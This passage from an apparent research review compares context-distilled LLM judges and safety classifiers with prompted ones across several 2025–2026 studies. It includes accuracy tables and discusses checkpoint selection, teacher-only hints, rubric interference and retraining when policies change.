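| Best three | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Best three | Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |
| Best three | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% |
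| Last three | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1% | 77.5% | 75.3% |
| Last three | Llama 3.2 3B | 60.8% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| Last three | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 75.7% | 73.3% |
| Last three | Qwen3 8B | 79.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% |

Distillation beat the prompt by 4 to 14 points in Ye and colleagues' tests and lost to it by 0.3 to 2.4 points in Wang and colleagues'. Each of the four losses is small enough to be chance. Ye and colleagues chose the best checkpoints, which favours the distilled models because the prompted model has only one version to score. That probably doesn't explain a gap of 14 points, but the studies also used different prompts, and Wang and colleagues trained for twice as long. Wang and colleagues' results are a better guide to what a builder should expect, since nobody can pick the best checkpoint by its score on future cases.

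Part of the students' improvement may have come from learning the answer format. Without the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B scored 30.7% on yes-or-no questions, which suggests that many of its outputs contained no usable answer.

Neither study shows whether a student can absorb a detailed policy. The safety prompt that Ye and colleagues used lists things to consider, such as factual accuracy, emotional tone and different sides of an argument, but it doesn't define hate speech or give any rules about what to allow. A 2,000-token policy with exceptions could be much harder to learn.

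Wang and colleagues also put the prompt back into the students' input. This overturned 4.8% to 7.5% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. Overall accuracy fell slightly for three of the models and rose by almost 4 points for Llama 3.2 3B. The students had trained only on inputs without the prompt, so this looks like another case of train–test mismatch. A training penalty for giving different outputs with and without the prompt reduced the share of overturned verdicts to 2.0% to 4.2% and raised the students' accuracy without the prompt by about 1 point.

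### Hints that only the teacher sees

Other researchers use the method to train better judges rather than to replace a prompt. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed the teacher a human annotator's one- or two-sentence explanation of why one response was better. These explanations differ for every pair, so the student can't reproduce them for a new pair, but it can still learn which criteria tend to matter for which kinds of request.

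The table gives average accuracy on two benchmarks for judges trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct verdicts, and for judges trained by distillation.

| Judge | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Distillation on selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 76.1% | 77.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

For the last column, Hong and colleagues ignored the 70% of tokens where the explanation most increased the teacher's certainty. They think training on those tokens teaches the student to memorise particular wordings. Ignoring them would also make sense if the teacher was relying most heavily there on information the student couldn't have.

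Chen and colleagues similarly showed a reference rubric for each pair to the teacher only. Removing this part of the training lowered their 4-billion-parameter reward model's average accuracy from 79.7% to 78.9%. It had a larger effect on the criteria the model wrote, lowering a measure of how well they matched human feedback from 35.3% to 28.8%.

Neither study's main results include a judge that keeps the extra text in its input, so they don't show how much the student loses by not seeing it.

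### Teaching a judge to ignore extra context

The same kind of training can also work in reverse, with a student that receives more context than its teacher. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) starts from the finding that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change when other criteria are in the prompt. The student receives the whole rubric and learns to match a teacher that receives one criterion at a time. This isn't context distillation in the usual sense, because the rubric stays in the input, but it directly targets the harm done by extra context.

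On a set of scientific questions, Qwen3-8B gave the same verdict on every criterion, whether it read them separately or together, for 59% of answers, up from 22%. On medical conversations the share rose from 22% to 34%, but the larger Qwen3-32B didn't improve there. These figures measure consistency, and a judge could become more consistent by repeating the mistakes it makes when it reads each criterion alone.

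### When the rules change

A builder can change a policy in the prompt by editing the prompt, but to change one in the student's weights, the builder has to judge the training items again under the new rules and retrain. Snell and colleagues tested whether a second round of distillation can overwrite the first. They trained a student to perform one of four tasks according to a number in the input, then reassigned the numbers and retrained it. The retrained student's accuracy was 70% when the number matched the task, compared with 81% for the teacher.

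When each number appeared with only one kind of text during training, the student still scored 61% with the wrong number, so it was mostly recognising the text and ignoring the number. Mixing the texts reduced that score to 16%. A judge meant to apply several absorbed policies should therefore see the same kinds of response under each policy during training. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly leaves a short identifier in the agent's input to indicate which policy applies.

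Adding an amended rule to a distilled judge's prompt might avoid retraining, but the judge could keep following the old rule. Wang and colleagues' penalty could make this worse, because it trains the student to give the same output with or without the prompt. They tested only the original prompts. *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents* (2025) describes a suitable test, in which a model that has internalized one policy receives a changed version in its input. Items whose correct verdict differs between the two versions would show which policy a judge is following.

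*Shieldstral* (2026) is an alternative when rules change often. This safety classifier is trained to read a yes-or-no policy question with each item, so a builder can change the question without retraining the classifier.
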